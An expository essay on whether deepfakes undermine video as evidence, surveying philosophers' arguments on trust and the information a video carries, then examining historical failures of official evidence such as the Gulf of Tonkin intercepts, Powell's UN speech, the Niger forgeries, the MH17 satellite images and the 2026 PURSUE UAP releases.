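On a fourth view, trust in the speaker decides whether people accept an extraordinary claim. A signature helps only viewers who trust the certificate authority behind it, and a custody log helps only those who trust the people who kept it. No technique will convince someone who distrusts everyone involved. When a speaker has earned trust, people seldom ask for technical proof. For example, most people who have heard that two black holes collided more than a billion years ago believe it without any video, because physicists say so.

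In the earlier odds calculation, a signed video had a likelihood ratio of only about 5 for a viewer who thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that the ministry would fabricate it. If that viewer lowered the estimate to 1 in 10,000, the same video would have a ratio of about 89.

### Rini on recordings as a backstop

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini writes that listeners expect a speaker to be honest and competent. People who keep misleading others get a reputation as liars or idiots, and fear of this reputation gives even the unscrupulous a reason to be careful. Rini argues that recordings strengthen this reason, and she calls them an "epistemic backstop" for what people say.

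Recordings can correct false statements after the fact. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Recordings also discourage false statements, because anyone describing a public event knows that a camera may have caught it. Rini thinks this second effect matters more.

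She worries less about fakes fooling people than about a series of what she calls backstop crises, in which a public figure dismisses a damaging recording as fake and nobody can settle whether it is. After enough of these, people would trust a recording only as far as they trusted whoever supplied it, as they do with a painting. Speakers would then have less reason to be honest, because they could dismiss any recording that contradicted them.

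If viewers believe a video only because they trust the ministry, the video can't also be their reason for trusting the ministry. That part of the argument needs no further evidence, but the prediction of decline does. Rini suspects that recordings have made people more honest, but her support consists of examples, and she calls her claims about the crises speculative. She also has to assume that no other check would replace recordings.

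People have known about doctored photographs for decades without losing faith in one another's word. Rini's explanation is that video has backed up photographs as well as testimony, and that until recently nobody could fake a video to order. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, and said that none of the cameras present had captured it. Reporters then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him doing it. The videos were convincing partly because faking both so quickly would have been close to impossible. Doing so is now much easier, at least for short clips.

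### Fallis on the information a video carries

Another philosopher, Don Fallis, argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that fakes reduce how much information even genuine videos carry. He treats a video as a signal, which carries information to the extent that it changes the probability of what it depicts. His argument doesn't depend on how recordings affect people's honesty.

In *Real Fakes*, Keith Raymond Harris (2022) explains the argument using Fallis's comparison with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have similar colouring. Suppose 100 coral snakes live in a valley where no other snake looks like them. A hiker who sees the colouring can be sure the snake is venomous. If 300 lookalike king snakes then move in, the chance that a snake with that colouring is venomous falls to one in four, although the coral snakes have not changed.

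In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis said that once fakes are cheap and easy, videos would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". Probability theory implies that convincing fakes weaken video as evidence, but how much depends on how common they are where the viewer found the video. Similarly, if the harmless king snakes that mimic coral snakes all live on the far side of a river, a hiker on the near side can still rely on the colouring to identify a coral snake as well as before.

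*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) accepts that fakes may cause more false alarms but argues that the threat could still be negligible. *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) disputes Fallis's and Rini's conclusions and doubts that the technology is well suited to producing believable political misinformation. A reply that relied on fakes looking unconvincing would be hard to defend after the viewing experiments of 2025 and 2026.

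Harris concludes that the threat fakes pose to knowledge depends on how likely convincing ones are to turn up, which in turn depends on people's motives as well as their tools. A video of a politician using a slur therefore deserves more suspicion than one of the same politician saying a platitude, even if both are equally easy to fake. Counting the fakes that exist isn't enough to judge the threat, because someone may have been about to release a fake when the genuine video appeared. Nor does the ability to make fakes threaten knowledge by itself, since people are always able to lie and we still learn from what they tell us.

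Footage of a strange craft is about the hardest kind to trust on its own, because pranksters, advertisers and hostile intelligence services all have reasons to fake it. Few people have any reason to fake footage of a minister opening a bridge. Viewers therefore have to rely more on something other than the footage when a claim is more extraordinary.

### Harris and Habgood-Coote on trusted sources

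In *Video on demand*, Harris (2021) argues that viewers can rely on the source of a video. Even a very realistic video may convince nobody if it comes from a dubious source, while a poor one may convince people who trust whoever sent it. Parents who have heard rumours of poisoned Halloween sweets can still accept sweets from neighbours they know, and people can likewise learn from videos on channels they have good reason to trust, however many fakes circulate elsewhere.

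Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Barry Stroud. A man wakes in a locked room full of televisions and can't tell whether the pictures show real events. Agreement between the screens doesn't help him much, and AI could now produce any number of fakes that agree. René Descartes had a similar doubt about his senses and answered it by arguing that God would not allow systematic deception. Harris gives trusted sources the same role for video. In 1969 people around the world learned from a live broadcast that a man had walked on the Moon, partly because they trusted the broadcasters.

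Trust in the source explains how people can still learn from video when fakes are common, but this assumes that the trusted channel is reliable and that its owner controls it. Harris notes that in July 2020 hackers posted a cryptocurrency scam from the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent users. Digital signatures would have helped there. Harris also accepts that people can withhold trust unfairly, as some did over the Moon landing, or give it to the wrong source.

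In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that watching a video was never as direct as seeing the event. Viewers depend on many people who make cameras, edit footage and publish it under shared rules, just as a person who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed and maintained it. Fakes break those rules, which makes the whole practice less reliable, but people were breaking such rules long before AI.

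He gives several examples. After the Paris Commune of 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert posed actors, pasted the heads of real Communards onto them and sold the results as pictures of atrocities. Film-makers staged naval battles of the Spanish-American War with toy boats. In 1985 the magazine *Whole Earth Review* put a doctored photograph of a UFO on its cover and announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything".

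Newspapers recovered from a period of widespread fakery without a technical fix. In the 1880s American journalists commonly invented details to liven up a story, and printers routinely altered pictures. By the late 1890s journalists were using "fake" as an insult, and news photographers later built their professional reputation on not faking. Habgood-Coote suggests a similar effort against deepfakes, because people know more about enforcing rules than about suppressing a technology.

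This history makes a sudden collapse of trust less likely, but it is less reassuring about the next few years. The change in newspapers took decades, and one New York paper was still printing composite scenes in the 1920s. It also relied on a profession that could shame its members, and anonymous accounts don't face that pressure. Habgood-Coote's case also rests partly on his 2023 description of most deepfakes as crude and hard to make well, which is no longer true.

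### *Disclosure Day*

A popular version of the argument appeared in June 2026, after the release of Steven Spielberg's film *Disclosure Day*. In the film, a whistleblower and a television meteorologist from Kansas City broadcast secret footage of captured aliens. The whole world stops to watch and believes it, and an imminent war is called off.

404 Media's *Disclosure Day's Delusion* (2026) calls this ending wildly implausible. It argues that viewers would call the footage AI or propaganda, especially since it reaches them through cable news, which many of them distrust. In the film, the networks run the footage through a detector that classifies it as real. 404 Media objects that real detectors are often wrong, and that people could choose one that gave the answer they wanted. It adds that the public has already seen UFO videos from the US military and showed little interest.

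The objection to detectors is sound, given how badly they did on crisis footage. The public's indifference to the military's videos is weaker evidence of disbelief. Many people may have accepted that the videos were authentic but seen only a blurred shape they couldn't interpret. Clear footage of a living creature, together with tissue that laboratories in several countries could examine, might get a very different reception. 404 Media's claim that nobody believes anything they see is also too sweeping. If Harris is right, much would depend on who released the footage, and more people might believe it if it came from several sources with different audiences.

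### How governments spend their credibility

Governments can lose the trust that this view depends on. On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer arrested over a protest at a Minnesota church, altered so that she appeared to be sobbing. The account of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had already posted the original, in which Levy Armstrong was not crying, according to Fortune (2026). NOTUS reported in *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* that the altered version was highly realistic and had no watermark or label. Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026).

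Officials admitted the alteration and defended it as a joke. White House spokesman Kaelan Dorr wrote, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That defence has some force for the cartoonish AI images the White House often posts, because nobody mistakes a cartoon for a record of events. It is weak for a realistic picture of a real arrest, posted without a label on an official account. Like the king snakes crossing the river in Fallis's comparison, the altered picture gives anyone who knows about it a reason to doubt the next genuine photograph from the same account.

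President Trump has also posted a fabricated video making an extraordinary claim on his own account. In September 2025 he shared, and later deleted, an AI-generated clip made to look like a Fox News report, in which a fake Trump promised Americans access to "medbeds", imaginary hospital beds that some conspiracy theorists believe can cure any disease. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that he had seen the video, posted it and then taken it down.

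Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed an apparently real video as AI-generated. It showed someone throwing a bag from an upper window of the White House, and his press office had already told reporters that this was a contractor doing maintenance. Trump said the video was probably AI-generated because the windows were sealed and very heavy. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. A leader who does this makes it easier for others to dismiss his government's footage as fake.

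Different parts of a government should be judged separately. A joke from the White House press team is little evidence of how carefully NASA handles telescope data. But many viewers won't make that distinction, and the president or a press office may well be the one to announce an extraordinary finding.

Secrecy can also damage a government's credibility. Rini describes how Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in 2018 and disappeared from public view for months. When he appeared in a video, some opponents called it a deepfake and suspected that he was dead. The video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

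### Proposals for earning trust

If trust in the source decides whether people believe a claim, a government should start earning that trust long before it has anything extraordinary to announce. For example, an agency could reserve one account for evidence, keep jokes off it, label any altered image posted there, and discipline staff who broke these rules. This would apply Habgood-Coote's idea of enforced norms to official media.

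Promptly correcting mistakes would also help officials earn trust. The BICEP2 team joined the rival Planck team in an analysis that undid BICEP2's most famous result, which is a good reason to believe its later papers. The Justice Department missed a similar chance when it never publicly explained the editing of the Epstein video. A large agency that never admits a mistake is probably hiding some, though officials sometimes fear that admitting one will make them look unreliable.

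People also have good reason to give extra weight to statements that harm the speaker. If the ministry wants money for new radars, announcing a mysterious craft serves its interests, and 404 Media makes a similar complaint about the Pentagon's UFO releases. The same announcement would be more credible if it forced the ministry to admit that its air defences had failed for years. US courts use this reasoning to admit some second-hand statements that went against the speaker's interest. Such a statement is evidence that the speaker is sincere, but not that they are competent.

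A further proposal is for named officials to sign the claim and bear a cost if they have misled people. A purely self-interested official will lie if

gain from the lie > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose an official gains 10 units from a lie and loses 100 if it is exposed. On average, lying leaves the official worse off once the chance of exposure is above 10 per cent. If the evidence is secret and that chance is only 2 per cent, the loss would have to exceed 500 to deter the lie. The penalty should fall on officials who invent or conceal evidence, or overstate their confidence, and not on those who make honest mistakes. If honest mistakes were punished too, cautious officials would keep quiet about anything uncertain.

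### The reply that trust needs something to rest on

The main objection to the trust view also follows from the formula. A penalty deters nobody if there is no chance of exposure, so accountability depends on someone being able to check the claim.

A good reputation is also evidence of honesty only if outsiders can check the source's claims. Suppose an agency has made 50 announcements and nobody has ever shown one to be false. If nobody could have checked them, a dishonest agency would have the same clean record, so the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of honesty. Now suppose outsiders expose one in five false announcements, and a dishonest agency lies half the time. Each of its announcements would have a 10% chance of being exposed as false, so its chance of a clean record after 50 would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 194. A clean record would then be strong evidence of honesty.

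Trust that rests only on character can go wrong. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, vouched for photographs of fairies taken by two girls in Yorkshire. Rini recounts that Kodak's technicians found no sign of faking in the negatives but refused to certify them. Conan Doyle considered whether the girls had photographed drawings, but dismissed the idea partly because one of them was said to have a "frank nature". The technicians had looked for tampering with the negatives, but sixty years later the women admitted that they had posed cardboard cut-outs in front of the camera.

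The White House picture shows why letting trust replace checking would be dangerous. People could compare the image with the original and with Levy Armstrong's own video, so she didn't need a better reputation than the government's to show that it was false. Rini points out that recordings have helped people whose word others tend to discount, such as Black Americans who film police violence. If trust in the source decided everything, disputes like these would usually favour whoever already had more authority.

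Most people still have to take the checkers' word, so a ministry could let people whom different audiences already trust do the checking. It could give its original file and radar data to a critical newspaper, a university and a rival government, and let each publish its findings. A viewer who distrusts the ministry may trust one of them. This would not persuade someone who distrusts all of them, and experiments are needed to find out how many such people there are.

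A source's record of honesty about claims that outsiders can check may also be a poor guide to its honesty about other claims. A space agency that reports its launches accurately knows that amateurs with telescopes can track the rockets. They can't check its statements about a classified sensor, so its record on launches is much weaker evidence that those statements are true.

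## Whether forgery explains past failures of official evidence

How far people should trust a government depends partly on why its evidence has failed before. If the evidence was usually faked, signatures and forensic examination are the right remedies. If officials usually misread genuine material or left out the parts that contradicted them, a signature would have authenticated the evidence without correcting the mistake. Nobody has shown that the Epstein jail video was faked, yet official explanations of it turned out to be wrong. BICEP2's measurements were real, but the scientific claim based on them also turned out to be wrong.

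Governments have also offered evidence when war was at stake, and in several cases historians and investigators have since worked out in detail what went wrong.

### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the Maddox and another destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported a second attack, which never happened. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam within hours, and Congress soon passed the resolution that he used to expand the war.

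The ships' own evidence was poor. Radar contacts appeared from all directions and vanished. The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds, and the two crews thought they had dodged over two dozen torpedoes. Officers later realised that nearly all the torpedo noises were their own propellers echoing off the rudders as the ships swerved. Navy pilots overhead saw no boats. The commander at the scene, Captain John Herrick, reported "many doubts" within an hour and suggested searching for wreckage in the morning.

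The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, supplied intercepted messages that seemed to settle the matter. Its historian Robert Hanyok later reviewed them in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. A listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam had warned that North Vietnamese boats were preparing an operation against the destroyers. But the intercepted message did not specify a target. The Vietnamese phrase that analysts took to mean "military operations" can also mean a long journey, and a navy post in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling. At almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai itself reported that the torpedo boat named in the warning was damaged and waiting for a tow.

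The other important intercept looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle. In the NSA's translation, the sender had "sacrificed two ships", but the post in the Philippines had translated the phrase as "two comrades". Hanyok found that the NSA had probably joined two unrelated messages, one about the real fight on 2 August and one about what looked like aircraft falling into the sea, which were probably American flares. The message was also timed 53 minutes before the destroyers' crews considered the fight over. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs listed five reasons to believe the attack had happened, and two of those reasons came from this translation.

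The intercepts were genuine, so a signature on them would have passed verification. North Vietnam had lost men on 2 August, so a message about sacrificed comrades was about as likely without a second attack as with one. Its likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1.

The error then survived partly because the NSA left out contrary evidence. Its October 1964 chronology used six of the 59 intelligence reports that bore on the supposed attack. The other 53 included reports that the North Vietnamese navy was busy salvaging its damaged boats and had told a tug to avoid the Americans. The chronology also failed to mention that American listeners picked up no orders, position reports or talk between boats on 4 August, though they had picked up all three during the real attack.

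Hanyok concluded that NSA staff had deliberately selected intelligence to fit the Navy's account but had not manufactured any, and he found no support for the claim that the administration had pressed them to do it. The NSA's policy director, Louis Giles, disputed the charge in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He agreed that there had been no attack, but argued that the agency had sent out all its intercepts, had written the chronology only for internal use, and had told the White House that "ships" might mean "comrades". Johnson's memoirs mention both readings, which supports Giles on the last point.

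The original Vietnamese text could settle which translation was right, but it is missing. Giles thought the NSA might have destroyed it routinely to save space. Hanyok's *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006) points out that the missing items were finished reports, which the NSA normally kept, and that no others of their kind had disappeared from the file. It also cites a December 1967 letter in which the head of another intelligence agency said the original intercepts were in NSA storage. A custody log would have shown who had the text last, but it would have helped the public only if released, and the NSA kept even Hanyok's 2001 study secret for more than four years. According to History News Network, the New York Times reported that senior officials feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq.

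Waiting a day might have done more good than any of this. On 18 September 1964, two other destroyers in the gulf fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The military chiefs prepared another retaliatory strike but ordered a search first. The search found no debris or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate. He already had his resolution, so the search may not have been the only reason.

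### Powell's satellite images

On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and still wanted a nuclear one. He used satellite photographs, recordings of Iraqi officers and the accounts of defectors. American forces invaded the next month and found no chemical or biological stockpiles. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out why the intelligence agencies had been mistaken. Its *Case Study* says of the agencies' main pre-war judgments, "These assessments were all wrong."

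Different kinds of evidence in the speech failed for different reasons. The photographs were real. One pair, reproduced with the speech in The White House's *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), shows a bunker at the Taji ammunition depot. In the first picture, a small security building and a truck stood beside the bunker. Powell identified the truck as a decontamination vehicle and called the building and truck "sure signs" of chemical weapons. In the later picture, the truck was gone and UN inspectors were arriving. Powell admitted that such images were hard for the average person, and for him, to interpret.

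The photographs showed a building and a truck, and analysts inferred everything else. A tanker that can wash off nerve agent looks much like a firefighting water tanker, which any ammunition depot needs. According to the commission's findings, as quoted in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs*, analysts relied too heavily on these trucks when they judged that Iraq had restarted its chemical weapons programme. They also misunderstood the limits of their satellites. The agencies had begun photographing the suspect sites more often, so they would have seen more trucks even if Iraq was moving no more than before.

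Nine days after the speech, Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council that the two pictures of the depot were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine. Powell had given a date only for the later picture. Viewers needed evidence from the weeks in between to judge whether Iraq had cleaned up the depot for the inspectors, and nobody could supply it.

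When inspectors found nothing at Taji, Powell took it as a sign that Iraq had known they were coming. A tip-off was possible, but an empty bunker can't make hidden weapons more likely than they were before the search. Suppose inspectors would miss real weapons seven times in ten because of tip-offs. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that weapons exist by 0.7. Ten such searches lower the odds by a factor of about 35, provided a single leak didn't spoil them all. The commission found that some analysts had instead treated contrary evidence as proof of how well Iraq was hiding things.

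Powell's speech even included genuine video of an Iraqi jet spraying what he described as 2,000 litres of simulated anthrax. UN inspectors had obtained the video years earlier. It was evidence of a past Iraqi test, but hardly any evidence of what Iraq possessed in 2003.

### Powell's intercepts

Powell also played three recordings of Iraqi officers talking. Nobody has shown that any of them was fake, but Powell added to what the officers said. In one recording, an officer at headquarters told another that inspectors were looking for forbidden ammunition. In Powell's version, the officer also said he had sent an order to "clean out" all the areas and make sure nothing was there. The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) quotes the journalist Bob Woodward, who wrote that these words were not in the recording and that Powell had decided to add his own interpretation.

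In another recording, a commander told a subordinate to remove the expression "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Powell then spoke as if he were the officer, adding a warning that was not on the tape, that people were listening and nobody should give away "that we have these horrible agents". In These Times' *The Proof Is in the Padding* compared the speech with the State Department's own translation and reported that a widely read Slate summary had already mixed Powell's paraphrase with the Iraqis' words.

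Even the accurate parts were weak evidence of weapons. An army might order its officers to search scrap yards before an inspection because it had kept chemical shells, or because it had destroyed them and was afraid of overlooking an old one. Council members also could not know how many other conversations the United States had recorded, or whether officers in those had said that nothing was left.

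State Department analysts had raised a similar objection before the speech. The Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq* reports that they argued against using an intercept in the nuclear section because it was "taken out of context" and "highly misleading". A custody log tying every translated line to its place in the recording would have quickly exposed the added words, as would publishing the full recordings with an independent translation.

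### Curveball

The most alarming claim in the speech was that Iraq made germ weapons in trucks and railway carriages. Powell had no photograph of these mobile factories, so he showed drawings. He said his main source was a chemical engineer who had supervised one of the factories and was present when an accident killed 12 technicians. He added that three other sources supported the account.

The engineer was Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi defector whom intelligence agencies called Curveball, and he had made up his account. The WMD Commission found that virtually all the intelligence on mobile factories came from him. Powell's four sources therefore provided little more evidence than one source would have, much like the copies of one agency's feed, so one person's lie was enough to make the claim fail.

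An official report stated that American analysts had built a working copy of such a factory. The arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg investigated and concluded, according to FAS, that they had not, and that the drawings were apparently all anyone had prepared. A technical drawing can make one man's story look like an observation. Metadata or a digital signature would have correctly shown that a US government artist drew the trucks, but not whether the story was true.

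Some officials doubted Curveball before Powell's speech. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that a CIA officer remembered warning the agency's director, George Tenet, by telephone at about midnight before the speech. Tenet told the commission that he didn't recall the warning. Powell, who had been trying to remove doubtful material, never heard about these doubts.

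The speech also drew on a second fabricator, whom officials had formally discredited almost a year earlier. The commission blamed this partly on the lack of any rule requiring an agency to recall reports from a bad source. A custody log for testimony, with warnings about sources attached, might have kept both men's claims out of the speech.

After Powell presented his case, several Security Council members still wanted more time for inspections, according to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003). Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged that the evidence pointed to further Iraqi violations but included no hard proof of weapons. That was a fair reading of pictures of trucks and recordings of nervous officers, and reaching it took no forensic skill.

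### The Niger documents

The case for war also included a real forgery, a set of papers suggesting that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq several tons of uranium. A foreign government had given them to the United States. Bush mentioned an Iraqi search for African uranium in his State of the Union address in January 2003, citing British intelligence. In February Washington passed the papers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had asked for information. Washington attached a warning about their reliability, according to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003).

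VOA reported that the IAEA collected genuine correspondence from Niger's government and compared its format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect documents. The forger had done poor work. Sources told CNN (2003) that the president's signature looked "childlike". Another letter, dated October 2000, used the paper of a 1980s military government, and its supposed author had not been foreign minister for 14 years.

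On 7 March, after a check that took about a month, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and that "these specific allegations are unfounded", as quoted in Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*. Four days later the CIA wrote that it did not dispute this finding.

The Niger letters are the best case for forensic examination. The examination required genuine letters for comparison and an examiner with no stake in the answer, but no special technology. Digital signatures would also have helped, if Niger's government had used them on its letters. A log showing where the papers had been before they reached an intelligence service would have raised doubts sooner.

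The exposure didn't stop the invasion, which began 13 days later. Forgery was a small part of the nuclear case, and Powell could have given almost the same speech without the forged letters. The WMD Commission traced the agencies' mistake mainly to real aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies believed were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996, and post-war investigators concluded that they were for rockets.

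### The MH17 images

A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later, the Russian defence ministry presented satellite photographs that seemed to implicate Ukraine. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Defense Ministry Doctored MH17 Satellite Images* (2015), the photographs appeared to show Ukrainian Buk missile launchers at a base on 14 July. In pictures dated 17 July, the launchers were no longer at the base, and some appeared in a field near the aircraft's route.

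*Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images* (2015), by the investigative group Bellingcat, examines two of the pictures and concludes that the ministry had given false dates and that someone had altered the images. DW described the group's methods at the time. To check the dates, the group compared soil and vegetation with older pictures on Google Earth, and found that one image attributed to 17 July came from before 15 July. To look for alterations, it used error level analysis, in which an examiner saves a picture again and measures how much each area changes. The evidence for false dates was much stronger, because a pasted area may change by a different amount, but so may a cloud or a sharp edge in an untouched picture.

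Bellingcat then bought a picture of the same base from the commercial satellite company DigitalGlobe. Bellingcat's *17 July Satellite Imagery Comparison* (2015) states that this picture was taken within 36 minutes of the time on the ministry's image, even allowing for uncertainty about the time zone. If both times were correct, the two images should show nearly the same ground. Bellingcat found differences that supported its conclusion that the ministry's image was older than its stated time.

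The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis later examined the pictures with specialist software and found heavy editing. KHPG quotes Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, as saying someone had added clouds and Buk launchers to some of them. According to StopFake, the accompanying report urged Russia to give its originals to the international investigators. In 2022 a Dutch court found that a Buk fired from territory held by Russian-backed separatists had brought down the aircraft, and it convicted three men in absentia of murder.

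Forgery does explain this failure, but an ordinary signature would not have prevented it. The ministry published the pictures on its own website, so nobody doubted where they came from, and it could have signed them after editing them. A satellite that signed each picture as it took it would have been harder to abuse, but only if someone outside the ministry held one of the keys, as in Simmons's seismometer. The commercial image was more useful because anyone could buy it and Russia did not control the camera.

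### The missiles in Cuba

On 25 October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the UN, showed the Security Council aerial photographs as evidence that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, dismissed them as fakes. Three days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

Zorin's accusation had some precedent. In April 1961 Stevenson had shown the UN a photograph of a bomber with Cuban markings as proof that defecting Cuban pilots had attacked their own airfields. The CIA had painted on the markings without Stevenson's knowledge. If belief depended only on a speaker's record, few people should have believed his later photographs of the missiles.

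The 1962 photographs of Cuba were also hard to read. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, recalled that the first ones looked to him like the clearing of a field for a farm, or the basement of a house. The president had to rely on photo interpreters, as Powell did 40 years later. But the interpreters of 1962 had more evidence. They could see objects about 20 metres long and the vehicles that carried them, while Powell's interpreters had a truck that might be associated with something inside a bunker. They could also compare what they saw with technical manuals that a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had passed to the West. Aircraft went back repeatedly, sometimes at low altitude, and each flight could have shown that the claim was wrong.

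Stevenson could also offer a test by challenging Zorin to have Cuba admit a UN team, which the Americans would direct to the sites. The offer would have been very risky if the US government had invented the missiles. Cuba never let inspectors in, but when the Soviets shipped the missiles out, their crews uncovered them on deck so that the Americans could count them.

The photographs were less important in persuading people than Stevenson's famous presentation suggests. The Organization of American States had backed a naval blockade two days before he spoke. When an American envoy offered to show Charles de Gaulle the photographs, the French president said that he accepted Kennedy's word, and looked at them only afterwards. Khrushchev already knew the missiles were there. His decision to withdraw them is the main reason people now remember the photographs as conclusive. If he had kept denying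 everything, some people might still dispute them.

### Sorting the failures by cause

In two of the six failures, someone had faked a document or an image. In a third, a witness had invented his story. In the other three, officials misread, misquoted or selectively showed genuine material. Forgery therefore explains some of the failures, but not all. Signing would not have stopped every forgery either, because the Russian ministry could have signed its own fakes.

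Six selected cases can't show what share of failures forgery causes. They are famous because somebody exposed them, so the list can't include undetected forgeries. Four of the six also come from one dispute over Iraq, in which the same agencies made the same assumption. Supporters of signing can fairly add that all six date from a time when convincing video was expensive to fake. Now that faking it is cheap, forgery may well account for a larger share of failures, though misreading and omitting evidence will remain as easy as they were in 1964.

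The table contains judgments about whether each remedy would have changed what people could reasonably conclude from the evidence. It is much harder to say whether a remedy would have prevented a war.

| Evidence | Main cause | Valid signature | Custody log | Independent sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonkin intercepts | Misread, then selectively shown | No, the messages were genuine | Partly, by preserving the Vietnamese text | Pilots saw no boats, but officials discounted this |
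| Powell's satellite images | Misread | No, the images were genuine | No | Yes, through inspections on the ground |
| Powell's intercepts | Selectively shown, with words added | No, the recordings were genuine | Yes, if it tied each translated line to the tape | Only by testing for the weapons themselves |
| Curveball's factories | Invented testimony | No, there was no recording to sign | Yes, if warnings had stayed attached to his reports | Yes, if inspectors could have checked his sites |
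| Niger documents | Forged | Yes, if Niger had signed its real letters | Yes, by exposing the gap in their origin | Not needed, since genuine letters exposed them |
| MH17 images | Forged | Only with a key outside the ministry's control | Only if outsiders kept it | Yes, a commercial satellite image helped expose them |
| Cuban missile photographs | No failure | Might have answered Zorin's charge of fakery | Little | Already present in part, through Penkovsky's manuals |

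## Whether a claim can be checked when sensor data are secret

Bellingcat could test the Russian MH17 images because a commercial satellite had photographed the same base at about the same time. When a military aircraft films something small over the open sea, outsiders usually can't buy a second image to compare with the footage, and the government may hold the only data that could explain it.

Since May 2026, the US government has published military videos of unidentified objects through the Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE). Fake clips circulated alongside the releases, but hardly anyone disputes that the videos on the government's website came from military cameras. People disagree about what the videos show, and most of the numbers that could settle the matter are blacked out.

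### The PURSUE releases

On 19 February 2026 President Trump wrote on social media that he would direct the secretary of defense, whom his administration calls the secretary of war, and other officials to start releasing government files on UAP and alien life. The first release, on 8 May, consisted of 162 videos, pictures and documents dating from the 1940s to the 2020s (Trevithick, 2026, *The Newly Released Government UFO Archives Will Leave You Shrugging*). Six more followed between 22 May and 23 October. The eighth, on 20 November, added 40 documents and three videos (Anderson, 2026, *Pentagon UAP files part 8*). Anderson found no proof of alien craft in any of the eight releases.

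The government describes the cases as "unresolved". The Department of War's *Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE)* (2026) defines the word to mean that the government can't definitively determine what was observed, sometimes because it lacks the data. It is not a finding that the objects were strange. The department reports resolved cases separately.

The archive is therefore a selected sample. It leaves out clear footage of a bird, because that case gets resolved, but may include footage in which the bird is a blurred dot. When an agency publishes only its most puzzling clips, the number of clips is hardly evidence for or against an extraordinary claim.

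The department offered no interpretation of the files. An official told Trevithick that it would not comment on any of them, "so that the American people can make up their own minds". Sean Kirkpatrick, a former director of the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which investigates UAP reports for the Pentagon, told Scientific American's *The Pentagon just started releasing UFO files* that releasing files without analysis or context would only fuel speculation. The Next Web objected that publication shifted interpretation from institutions that have classified data to a public that does not. The eighth release did include some analysis. *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (David, 2026) reproduces a slide from it on which AARO summarised its preliminary work on an unexplained radar detection over the western United States in 2023.

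In at least one case, AARO itself had little information. The FBI sent it a still image from 2025 that was already redacted and came without a mission report. The date on the image is wrong because nobody had set the system's clock.

### Why a video doesn't give a speed

*Limits on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos* (Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu, 2026) reviewed all 112 sensor videos in the first five releases and found that none contains enough information to calculate an object's speed, though many seem to show something moving very fast.

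A camera measures directions. It can record how quickly the direction to an object changes, which is the object's angular rate, but turning that into a speed takes a distance:

speed across the line of sight = angular rate × range

The range is the distance from the camera to the object, and the angular rate is in radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees). A fly near your face and an airliner on the horizon can cross a window in the same time, but the formula gives the airliner a much higher speed because its range is greater.

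The result is also only the object's speed relative to the camera. Some or all of it may come from the motion of the aircraft carrying the camera, just as a parked car seems to rush past when seen from a moving train. To calculate the object's own velocity, an analyst also needs the aircraft's velocity. The analyst must also know how fast the range is changing, because motion straight towards the camera hardly shows on the screen.

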